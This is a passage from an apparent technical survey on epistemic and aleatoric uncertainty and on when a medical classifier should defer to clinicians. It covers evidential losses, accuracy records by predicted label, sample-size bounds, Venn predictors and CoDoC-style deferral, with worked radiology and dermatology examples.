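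For squared error, if the penalty applies to every film, the best belief is a bell curve centred on the observed frequency, with a variance of λ/2, as long as it stays clear of 0 and 1. The variance doesn't depend on the number of films, so with λ at 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.07 for both the eight films of children and the thousand films of adults. Matching the spread of Beta(7,3) would require a λ of about 0.038, and matching Beta(700,300) would require about 0.0004, so no single value gives both. A designer could make λ shrink as data accumulates, but Bengs and colleagues reply that the uncertainty would then come from the designer's schedule and not from the learner.

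In their simulations, the entropy of the best belief depended heavily on λ. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, it was 0 with λ at 0.00001, 4.9 with λ at 0.1, and 8.2 with λ at 10, compared with just under 10 for a flat belief. More tosses narrowed the belief at the larger values of λ, in the pattern expected if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset instead of to each toss. But multiplying both the number of tosses and λ by ten gave almost exactly the same result.

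This left open whether a different loss might work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that none seems to. To see why, suppose a loss assigns a reported belief the value l₁ if the film turns out to show pneumonia and l₀ if it does not. Someone who knows that the rate is 0.6 expects a loss of 0.6 l₁ + 0.4 l₀. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.25 expects the same loss, because only the average probability matters for a single film. This is true of every report they could make, so the same reports are best for both, and no loss can make each person's honest report their only best choice.

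A loss is "proper" if nobody can expect to do better under it by misreporting their belief. Bengs and colleagues prove that, for classification, no loss that meets either of two conditions is proper. The first condition is that the loss varies almost continuously with the reported belief and falls exactly when the belief gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. The second is that, for some outcome, a belief that gives it a lower average probability gets the lower loss, and the remaining outcomes meet a technical condition. Losses that pull strongly towards flat beliefs behave in this second way. Bengs and colleagues say that the two conditions do not cover every possible loss. They prove a similar result for numerical predictions, which covers the best-known evidential method for that task.

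The first condition, as stated, is slightly overstated. The squared error of the average probability satisfies it, and honest reporting does minimise that loss. However, every other report with the same average minimises it equally well. This tie makes the loss unhelpful for deferral, because the tied beliefs may be as different as "0.6, from long experience" and "either 0.95 or 0.25". The short argument above rules out a loss that breaks the tie, without using either condition.

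This limit applies to checking a model as well as to training it. With one outcome per film, no score computed film by film can show whether the reported spread reflects the model's actual epistemic uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the model reports.

### Evidential networks against retrained ones

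A simulation can avoid this problem, because its designer knows the true probabilities and can generate as much data as needed. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) used one to test evidential networks in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the variation in predictions as a reference. If an evidential network trained on one of those sets represents its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, its output should have about the same spread. The reference depends on the choice of network and training method, so Jürgens and colleagues don't claim it is the true epistemic uncertainty, but it is a reasonable target for a network of that kind.

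The task had a single input and two classes, with true probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. When the training loss averaged over draws from the belief, the evidential network's output was close to a single point, as the theorems predict. Adding a penalty widened the output, but it remained far from the reference, especially in the region with no training data. Varying the penalty's strength made little difference.

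Some evidential methods score only the average prediction instead. This removes the pressure towards false certainty, but the loss then doesn't determine how certain the network should be. Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) both predict 0.7, so they get the same loss. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights, the parameters varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty made the runs more similar.

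They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget". The penalty's strength roughly fixes the total uncertainty the network assigns to the training data, and the network distributes that total among the cases. The distribution may still be informative. Evidential networks do well at tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, which only require that unfamiliar inputs get higher values than familiar ones. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologist hours also only has to rank its films. But a hospital that pays for each consultation has to compare the estimate with a cost, and an estimate whose size depends on the penalty is of little use for that.

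### Two estimates that rise and fall together

A ranking by epistemic uncertainty is useful only if it differs from a ranking by aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and evidential networks. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

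Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet. A model has less data about them, so its epistemic uncertainty should also be higher. To estimate how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the images. Using a different formula for the split, they found correlations of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest of the original correlation to the formulas.

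Part of the reason may be arithmetical. The epistemic share of a Beta belief's variance depends only on a+b, which reflects the amount of evidence. If a network gave every film the same a+b, one estimate would be a fixed multiple of the other and their rank correlation would be 1. The two estimates can rank films differently only to the extent that the amount of evidence varies from film to film, and the theorems above give little reason to expect an evidential network to learn that variation well.

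Mucsányi and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's own uncertainty and the estimates from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis method detected slightly corrupted images better than any other method, and its estimates were unrelated to human disagreement. However, its developers' recipe calls for tuning it on examples of the corruption it has to detect, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one step more severe than in the tuning examples.

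Later work disagrees about what the high correlations mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats them as a symptom of limited data, because both numbers only estimate what unlimited data would do to the model's uncertainty. For example, Beta(7,3) has a mutual information of 0.047 nats, but more data would eventually lower the entropy by 0.29 if the true rate is 0.9 and raise it by 0.08 if the true rate is 0.5. On this view, the split is coherent in principle but may give little information about a particular film.

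Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, tried to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise by estimating each with a different part of the model. Their system judges statements about a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. The epistemic estimate is the disagreement among five small prediction modules, and the noise estimate comes from a separate output trained on how much human annotators disagreed. On a set of restaurant reviews, the noise estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of annotators who could not tell, against 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ensemble was not trained to predict disagreement. The epistemic estimate improved much less. Its correlation with the system's errors was 0.25, against 0.20, and errors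 are a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty because noise causes them too.

Mukherjee and colleagues say the two signals cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. That seems too strong, since quantities from different sources can still rise and fall together. The five modules also share one fixed language model, so their outputs will tend to be similar wherever that model fails to capture something.

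### Bias counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that these estimates are incomplete for a deeper reason. Statisticians divide a model's avoidable error into variance, which is how much its predictions would change with retraining, and bias, which is how far the average of those predictions is from the truth. Ensembles and similar methods measure disagreement, so at best they capture the variance. They miss the bias, and a model that estimates noise from its own errors will count that bias as noise.

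For example, the earlier model gave 0.7 for every film, but the true rate was 0.9 for films from the portable machine and 0.5 for films from the fixed one. Its noise estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The actual noise is 0.09 for the portable machine and 0.25 for the fixed one, which average 0.17. The estimate is 0.04 too high because it includes the square of the model's error.

Jiménez and colleagues show the same effect with an ensemble that had to learn a curve from noisy points. The curve wiggled sharply with almost no noise on the left, and was smooth with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, the networks all fitted curves that were too smooth in much the same way, so the ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty when the reverse was true. The networks were flexible enough to represent the true curve, but limited data and the usual safeguards against overfitting kept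 them from finding it, so a more flexible type of model is not a complete remedy.

Ensembles also miss part of the variance. Their members all learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training, such as the starting weights, but not how predictions would change with a different sample of patients. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of twenty fresh datasets, the variance of the predictions was higher than the estimate from a single ensemble of ten. Training each member on a random resample of the one dataset also gave estimates that were too low.

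They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking for bias separately. This seems a sensible default, but the estimate isn't a lower bound in every case. With λ at 0.01, the penalised belief about the adult films has a standard deviation five times too large. A sound estimate can also exceed the error on a particular film, because the predicted rate may happen to be right even when its uncertainty is high. Strong disagreement among the members still gives the hospital a reason to consider deferring, but agreement among them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

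### Whether to keep the distinction

Some researchers think the distinction itself is flawed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the two terms cover too many quantities. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for the spread of a model's parameters, the distance of an input from the training data, and the amount by which more data would reduce a prediction's uncertainty. These can differ widely. The paper instead bases uncertainty on the loss from a decision and asks how much of it would disappear if a specified learning method received data collected in a specified way. It argues that "reducible" has no definite meaning without those details.

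The distinction also has defenders. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who hold that it is still sound and that the problems come from limitations of the current mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues themselves argue that the rival measures don't contradict one another, because each follows from a different choice of loss. For logarithmic loss, they derive a sum of the average entropy, the mutual information and a bias term that compares the averaged prediction with the truth.

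When the members give 0.95 and 0.25, the first two parts are 0.549 and 0.422 bits, whatever the true rate is. The bias term is 0 if the true rate is 0.6 and 0.80 bits if it is 0.95. The model cannot compute this term, so Alamri and colleagues find, by a different route, the same gap that Jiménez and colleagues describe.

For deferral, the defenders have a point, because total uncertainty does not distinguish case A from case B. But calling a number "epistemic" does not settle how to use it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest sending cases with high aleatoric uncertainty to people and collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high, which is nearly the reverse of the epistemic rule. Either policy can be correct, depending on what the people know that the model does not.

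### Two labels for the same film

The impossibility argument applies only when each film comes with one label. Suppose instead that two radiologists read each film independently, and let q now be the rate at which radiologists would call that film positive. The chance that both call it positive is the average of q², which depends on the spread of the belief about q as well as its mean.

For the members that give 0.95 and 0.25, that chance is (0.95² + 0.25²)/2 = 0.4825. If the rate were known to be 0.6, the chance would be 0.6² = 0.36. The difference, 0.1225, is the variance of the belief, which is the variance form of epistemic uncertainty.

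| Belief about the film | Both positive | One of each | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.25, equally likely | 0.4825 | 0.235 | 0.2825 |
| 0.6, known | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The hospital can therefore check an ensemble by collecting the films on which its members split in this way and having each film read twice. If the ensemble's spread is right, the two readings will differ on about 23.5% of the films. If the films are simply ambiguous, they will differ on about 48%. A hundred films would be more than enough to tell these cases apart. The same check can expose a mistake that all the members share. If every member gives 0.6 but the readings differ on only 23.5% of the films, the films are of different kinds and the networks have failed to separate them. Smaller gaps, such as the one between Beta(7,3) and a known rate of 0.7, take far more data to detect.

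*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds the idea into training. The model learns to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, and it receives the first answer as an extra input when it predicts the second. If the model already had the true probability, the first answer would not help. In the example, a positive first reading raises the probability of a positive second reading from 0.6 to 0.80, and a negative one lowers it to 0.29. The size of the change indicates how much the model has left to learn. The paper proves that a model which uses the first answer whenever it helps will have the right variance, on average, over the cases it treats alike.

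*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of labels per case. If a model passes the paper's test, its estimate of the noise matches the true noise, averaged over all the cases that get the same prediction. The guarantee avoids the conclusion that Bengs and colleagues reached because it applies to groups of cases. A single film has one fixed rate, so a predicted distribution of rates can only be compared with the spread of rates across a group of films, which repeated labels make it possible to estimate. Two labels per film are enough for the mean and the variance, and each further label adds some detail about the shape.

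A patient either has pneumonia or does not, so a second label can only be another reader's opinion, and the hospital can only estimate uncertainty about what radiologists would say. If the second reader has seen the first one's report, the readings will agree too often and the method will overstate the model's epistemic uncertainty. Shared side information has a similar effect. If both readers know the blood test result for films like case A, and call 90% of them positive after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, both readings will be positive 51% of the time. Independent readings would both be positive only 36% of the time, given the model's prediction of 0.6, which is exactly right given the film. The model could not learn the source of this excess from films, but the excess is still useful for deferral because it shows that the readers know something the model was not given.

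The main obstacle is that most hospital logs, like most records of past predictions, have only one label per case, while research datasets sometimes have many labels per image. A hospital can still use such a log to count how often the model's predictions were correct.

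## Building a record of past accuracy by label

An accuracy record is a table of how often a model's past predictions proved correct, with a separate count for each predicted label. To build one, a hospital needs the model's predictions and the eventual outcomes, but no access to the model's inner workings. It can therefore keep a record even for software that it bought and cannot retrain. The procedure has six steps:

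1. Collect predictions on cases that played no part in training, and establish the true label of each case.
2. Group the cases by the label the model predicted.
3. Count the correct predictions in each group.
4. Attach a range to each proportion, to show how far it may be from the model's long-run accuracy.
5. Measure how often the person who would take over is right on the same kind of case.
6. For each label, keep the model's answer if the whole range lies above the person's accuracy, defer if it lies below, and gather more data if it includes that accuracy.

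If consulting the person has a cost, the hospital subtracts it from the person's accuracy first. Under 0/1 loss, this rule is the earlier inequality for deferral, with averages over a label replacing the losses on a single case.

The cases have to be new to the model because a large network can memorise its training data, and a perfect score on memorised cases does not show how accurate the model will be on the next patient. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same precaution for a related method, in which practitioners set a threshold using "calibration" cases kept out of the training set. The old and new cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of the data. Missing outcomes or a change in the mix of patients can break this condition.

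### Why the predicted label matters, not the true one

Suppose the hospital has a second classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign", "malignant" and "rare type". The hospital checks 2,126 of the classifier's predictions against biopsies or long-term follow-up.

| Predicted label | Actually benign | Actually malignant | Actually rare type | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
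| "benign" | 1,900 | 80 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.95 |
| "malignant" | 32 | 84 | 4 | 120 | 0.70 |
| "rare type" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,932 | 164 | 30 | 2,126 | |
| Share recognised | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.20 | | |

The right-hand column gives the accuracy for each predicted label, which doctors call positive predictive value and machine-learning researchers call precision. The bottom row gives the accuracy for each true label, called sensitivity or recall. For a new lesion, the hospital knows the predicted label but not the true one, so only the right-hand column can guide the decision.

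The two figures differ most for the rare type. The model recognised only 20% of the rare lesions, but it was right every time it predicted one. A hospital that relied on the 20% figure would defer all six "rare type" predictions, even though they were correct. It would still miss the other 24 rare lesions, because the model had labelled those "benign" or "malignant".

The full table also helps when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the hospital counts a missed cancer as equal to ten ordinary errors. The model's average loss on "benign" predictions is then (80 × 10 + 20)/2,000, or 0.41. A dermatologist who is wrong on 20% of the same lesions, all of them false alarms, has an average loss of 0.20. The hospital should then defer every "benign" prediction, even though the model is right more often than the dermatologist. The examples below use 0/1 loss again.

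### Three labels and three decisions

The ranges can be calculated from the Beta distributions in the X-ray example. With a flat starting belief, c correct predictions and w wrong ones give Beta(c+1, w+1). A 95% range leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The dermatologist in this example is right 80% of the time on each kind of prediction.

| Predicted label | Correct | Mean of the belief | 95% range | Decision |
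|---|---|---|---|---|
| "benign" | 1,900 of 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 | keep |
| "malignant" | 84 of 120 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.77 | defer |
| "rare type" | 6 of 6 | 0.875 | 0.59 to 0.996 | gather more data |

"Rare type" has the best score but the weakest evidence. The belief about its accuracy is Beta(7,1), so the chance that the accuracy is below x is x⁷. The chance that the model is less accurate than the dermatologist is therefore 21% (0.8⁷ = 0.21). Ten more correct predictions in a row would lift the bottom of the range just above 0.80. With one error, the hospital would need 24 correct out of 25 in total.

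If the hospital had to decide about just one more "rare type" prediction, only the mean would matter, and 0.875 is higher than 0.80. But that mean depends heavily on the starting belief. Beta(2,2), which slightly favours middling accuracies, would lower it to exactly 0.80, whereas the mean for "benign" would barely move. The hospital also expects more such lesions, so it has a reason to learn. It can run the model alongside the dermatologist, act on the dermatologist's answer, and record both answers with the biopsy result.

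The dermatologist's 80% accuracy should also be checked on the lesions that the model calls malignant, because these may be unusually hard for people too. Suppose the dermatologist reads the same 120 lesions and gets 96 right. The range for the dermatologist's accuracy is then 0.72 to 0.86, which overlaps the model's. The hospital can tell more clearly which is more accurate by comparing their answers case by case. If both were right on 72 lesions and both wrong on 12, the dermatologist alone was right on 24 and the model alone on 12. Assuming a uniform prior for how often the dermatologist is right when the two disagree, there is only about a 2% chance that the model is more accurate.

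### How many cases a label needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true accuracy is. For n independent predictions with the same chance of being correct, the probability that the observed share is off by at least ε is no more than 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of plus or minus 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and n is 738. Halving the margin would quadruple n. At the rates in the table, the hospital would have to check about 13,000 lesions to collect 738 "malignant" predictions, and about 261,000 to collect 738 "rare type" predictions.

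The hospital often needs far fewer cases. A margin of 0.15 is enough to show that an accuracy near 0.95 is above 0.80, and that takes 82 cases. The inequality is also cautious because it allows for the least favourable accuracy. For the 120 "malignant" predictions, it gives a range of 0.58 to 0.82, which includes the dermatologist's 0.80. The decision would therefore change from "defer" to "gather more data", although the dermatologist would see the lesions either way.

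The hospital does not have to fix the number of cases in advance. In Wald's sequential test, it compares two possible accuracies, say 0.9 and 0.7, and updates the ratio of their likelihoods after each outcome. A correct prediction multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an error divides it by 3. Stopping when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19 keeps the chance of choosing the wrong accuracy to roughly 5%, whichever of the two is true. After six correct "rare type" predictions the ratio is 4.5, and six more in a row would end the test. If the hospital instead recalculated a Hoeffding range after every case and stopped the first time the result looked good, it could be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

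*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the sequential test to cases where human verification is expensive and an AI judge is cheap but fallible. The method chooses whether the AI judge, a person, or the judge and then a person should assess each item. In simulations with varying costs of human review, it cost up to 36% less than the better of using only people or only AI. If nobody knows how the AI judge errs, the method begins with a pilot in which the judge and a person assess the same items. The hospital would therefore need a record of the judge's accuracy before it could use the judge to extend the classifier's record.

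### "Knows what it knows" learning

The figure of 738 also follows from a theory of when a learner may decline to answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, developed the theory for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and its actions determine what data it sees next. For each input, the program must either give an estimate within ε of the true value or return "I don't know", in which case it observes an outcome. The whole run fails if any estimate is off by more than ε. The chance of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a fixed bound, whatever the inputs and their order.

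Li and colleagues' simplest example with noise is a biased coin. The program returns "I don't know" for the first ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses and then gives the observed share of heads. An accuracy record is a set of such coins, one for each label, where heads means a correct prediction. For all k ranges to hold at once, Li and colleagues require each coin to meet the stricter limit δ/k. With three labels, this raises the requirement from 738 to 958 cases per label. With a hundred labels, it is 1,659 per label, or about 166,000 in total, so the total grows mainly because of the number of labels rather than the stricter limit.

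In this theory, "knowing" means knowing how often the model is right, not whether a particular prediction is right. Once the hospital has seen 738 "malignant" predictions and found 70% of them correct, it knows the model's accuracy well enough to conclude that it should defer. The guarantee also requires each label to have a fixed chance of being correct, so it does not cover a label whose cases differ in difficulty and arrive in an unfavourable order.

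Li and colleagues use a route-finding problem to show what can go wrong when a program cannot detect gaps in its knowledge. The program takes the middle of three routes, at a cost of 13, and fits a formula that matches every cost observed so far. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12, so the program always takes the middle route and never corrects the error. A better program would detect that the observed costs do not determine the top route's cost, and would try that route. A hospital could make the same mistake if it deferred "rare type" predictions after two early errors and stopped recording what the model would have predicted.

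Banning errors can greatly increase how often a program must answer "I don't know". When the rule to be learned joins some of n yes-or-no features with "and", a program that guesses when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A program that is not allowed to be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers, or about a thousand for 20 features. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies programs that may make some mistakes in exchange for fewer refusals. This suits deferral better, since the person who takes over also makes mistakes.

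### Pooling rare labels

A hospital can reduce the number of cases it needs by assuming that some labels have something in common. Li and colleagues illustrate how much an assumption can help with a bar owner who wants to predict fights from which of ten patrons are present, and who knows that one patron starts fights and another prevents them. Learning the outcome for each possible group separately could take 1,024 observations, but the owner's knowledge about the two patrons reduces that to at most 90.

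The simplest assumption is that the model is equally accurate on all its rare labels. Suppose there are 20 such labels with six predictions each, and 108 of the 120 predictions are correct. The range for their pooled accuracy is 0.83 to 0.94, so the hospital would keep all 20 labels. If each label were assessed separately, the range would extend down to 0.59 even for a label with all six predictions correct.

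The drawback is that a good average can hide poor accuracy on a particular label. For example, the model might be right half the time on two of the labels and nearly always right on the others. The hospital would then keep predictions that the dermatologist could improve on, and enlarging the pool would not reveal the mistake.

A compromise is to start with a belief based on the pool and update it with each label's own results. If the pool counts for ten imaginary cases, nine correct, the starting belief is Beta(9,1). A label with six correct out of six moves to Beta(15,1), with a mean of 0.94 and a range of 0.78 to 0.998. A label with three out of six moves to Beta(12,4), with a mean of 0.75, which is below the dermatologist's 0.80. The weight of ten is a judgement about how similar the labels are. A larger weight gives narrower ranges but makes a bad label harder to notice. Statisticians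 usually estimate the weight from how much accuracy varies across labels, which is difficult when each label has only a few cases.

### Venn predictors

A Venn predictor produces a range without a starting belief. It adds the new case to the record under each possible outcome and recalculates the accuracy each time. For the next "rare type" prediction, the range is 6/7 if the prediction is wrong to 7/7 if it is right. For "malignant", it is 84/121 to 85/121.

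| Predicted label | Bayesian 95% range | Hoeffding 95% range | Venn range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "benign" | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.9495 to 0.9500 |
| "malignant" | 0.61 to 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.694 to 0.702 |
| "rare type" | 0.59 to 0.996 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.857 to 1 |

The Venn ranges are much narrower than the Bayesian ranges because they show only how far one more outcome could move the observed frequency, so their width is always 1/(n+1). The Bayesian ranges describe uncertainty about the model's long-run accuracy on a label.

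Its guarantee concerns calibration. Suppose that, once the next outcome is known, six of the seven "rare type" predictions are correct. If the cases are exchangeable, the one error was equally likely to be any of the seven, so the newest prediction had a 6/7 chance of being correct. The same reasoning holds for any number of correct predictions, so the frequency that includes the actual outcome is calibrated. Before the outcome is known, however, the hospital knows only that this frequency is one of the two ends of the range.

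This guarantee does not mean that the long-run accuracy lies inside the range. A model that is right half the time on a label has a 1 in 64 chance of getting six out of six, and its Venn range would then be 0.857 to 1. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all possible records, including the 63 in 64 that contain at least one error. If the hospital compared the Venn range for "rare type" with the dermatologist's 0.80, it would keep the label based on only six cases. The range is a reasonable guide to the probability that the next prediction is correct (the Bayesian mean of 0.875 lies inside it), but a standing rule for the label should use one of the wider ranges.

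### Grouping cases by confidence score

A record by label treats all "malignant" predictions alike, whether the model gave them a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that builds a finer record by comparing a diagnostic model with clinicians at each level of the model's confidence score. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, but not the images (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

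The hospital could sort the scores into bins and compare accuracy in each, but some bins would contain very few cancers. CoDoC instead fits smooth curves to the scores, so that each case also contributes to the estimate at nearby scores. It then uses the curves to calculate the clinician's advantage over the model at every score, weighting how much finding disease matters relative to avoiding false alarms. It defers to the clinician where the advantage is positive, typically at middling scores. An older method searches directly for the thresholds that would have worked best on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but smoothing did better on a small American dataset.

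The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the result. Below, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
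| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The model was worse than the readers on both measures, but the combination could beat the readers on both because the model and the readers made different mistakes. CoDoC also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Some other gains came with losses. For example, when CoDoC deferred to a single reader, its sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points higher than the model's alone, but its specificity was 2.1 points lower. Dvijotham and colleagues still called the specificity "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five points.

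A second test used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, with five commercial models. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models and gave no significant gain for the two best. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed the system up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with that advantage, it barely improved on the two best models. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it spends money on deferral, although a poor result would rule out only deferral based on the confidence score.

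These results are several years old and came from stored data. Dvijotham and Cemgil state that nobody had tested the system in real clinical settings. A later prospective trial tested a similar idea with a different approach to deferral. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that, among 31,301 women, using AI to exclude low-risk examinations from human reading reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. This supports letting a model handle the clearest cases, but the trial did not test CoDoC's comparison between model and reader. Such trials are still uncommon. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found one randomised trial among 21 studies, none of which measured patient outcomes.

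Differences between labels can matter as well as differences in confidence. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading scarring of the liver, in which radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. A single accuracy figure for each would not have shown this difference. Choosing between the radiologist and the model reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

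### Similar cases and confused labels

A record can also use cases that resemble the new one, whatever label they received. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, use this approach to estimate a person's "correctness likelihood", the chance that the person will be right on a particular case. Few people have made enough recorded decisions for a direct count, so the method builds a model of the person in four steps:

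1. Collect the person's decisions on a small sample of cases.
2. Fit a set of simple rules that reproduces them.
3. Let the person correct the rules.
4. Apply the rules to past cases similar to the new one, and calculate how often they give the right answer, with more weight on the closest cases.

The method then compares this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence. Ma and colleagues tested it in an experiment where 293 people judged from personal and job details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Using the comparison to steer how much people relied on the AI led them to place their trust more appropriately than showing them only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. But the estimate is only as good as the rules, and a radiologist who reads films by trained intuition may not be able to write down or correct rules that reproduce those readings.

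Where several people could take over, the hospital can also record which labels each of them confuses. Bary and colleagues combine such records with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. In a common version, the hospital scores each calibration case as one minus the probability the model gave to its true label. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new lesion contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Over many lesions, at least 90% of the sets should contain the true label. Hullman and colleagues warn that this is an average, which some published work wrongly presents as a measure for the individual patient.

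Suppose the model gives a lesion probabilities of 0.55 for benign, 0.40 for malignant and 0.05 for rare type. The hospital would keep the model's answer if the set had only one label, but here the set is {benign, malignant}, so it defers. It then looks at how well each dermatologist has distinguished benign from malignant lesions in the past. If one was right on 80 of 100 such lesions and another on 92 of 100, the hospital sends the case to the second, even if the first is more accurate overall.

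The hospital needs only a table of how often each expert mistakes one label for another. Building it takes far less data than learning from images which expert suits which case. On skin-lesion images, Bary and colleagues used 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for the methods that learn to defer, and their method was more accurate with two of the three models they tried. The nine experts were simulated, so the result is little evidence of how stable a real dermatologist's confusions are.

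Their way of scoring experts also has a gap, because it counts only past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were in the model's set. Suppose a dermatologist reads 100 benign or malignant lesions, wrongly calls 30 of them "rare type", and is right on 65 of the other 70. The score is 65/70, or 0.93, although the dermatologist was right on only 65% of all 100. The score is fair if the hospital makes the dermatologist choose from the set. If the dermatologist may give any answer, the hospital should count those 30 errors too.

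## What accuracy by label does not reveal

The hospital found that 84 of 120 "malignant" predictions were correct, which put the model's accuracy on that label between 0.61 and 0.77. Neither the 70% accuracy nor the range measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. The range depends on how many predictions the hospital has checked. The 30% error rate may come from noise, things the model has not learned, or both, and it may vary widely between kinds of lesion.

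### The hospital's ignorance and the model's

Suppose the hospital keeps checking until it has 12,000 "malignant" predictions, of which 8,400 are correct. The range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71, so the hospital has a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on this label. The model itself is unchanged, and its "malignant" predictions are still wrong 30% of the time.

If the supplier retrains the model on many more lesions, the model's epistemic uncertainty will probably fall. But the hospital will know less about its software than it did before, because the old accuracy record describes a model that is no longer in use.

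The two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse because Beta distributions describe both. In the X-ray example, Beta(7,3) was a belief about how often a certain kind of film shows pneumonia. For the "rare type" label, Beta(7,1) is the hospital's belief about how often the model is right. Its wide range, 0.59 to 0.996, is compatible with a model that recognises these lesions perfectly. The hospital can narrow that range with more test cases, but ignorance in the model calls for more training data, a better model or deferral.

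### One accuracy, two subgroups

Even a perfectly measured accuracy of 70% has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 70% of all lesions that look like this are malignant, and nothing in the photograph distinguishes them from the other 30%. An ideal predictor would then also be right 70% of the time, so more training could not raise the accuracy.

But suppose that half of the 120 photographs were taken through a magnifying instrument and half with an ordinary phone, and that the model was right on 57 of the 60 magnified photographs but only 27 of the 60 phone photographs. Suppose also, for simplicity, that these shares, 0.95 and 0.45, are the true rates of malignancy in the two groups, and that the only labels are "malignant" and "not malignant". The model gives every lesion a 0.7 probability of being malignant. It is calibrated across all 120 lesions, because 70% of them are malignant,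 but its probability is too low for every lesion in the magnified group and too high for every lesion in the phone group.

On the phone photographs the model would do better to reverse its answer. "Malignant" is wrong 55% of the time there, and "not malignant" would be wrong 45% of the time. The dermatologist from the earlier example was right on 96 of the 120 lesions. If those were 54 of the magnified ones and 42 of the others, the hospital has these options:

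| Policy | Correct out of 120 | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every prediction | 84 | 0 |
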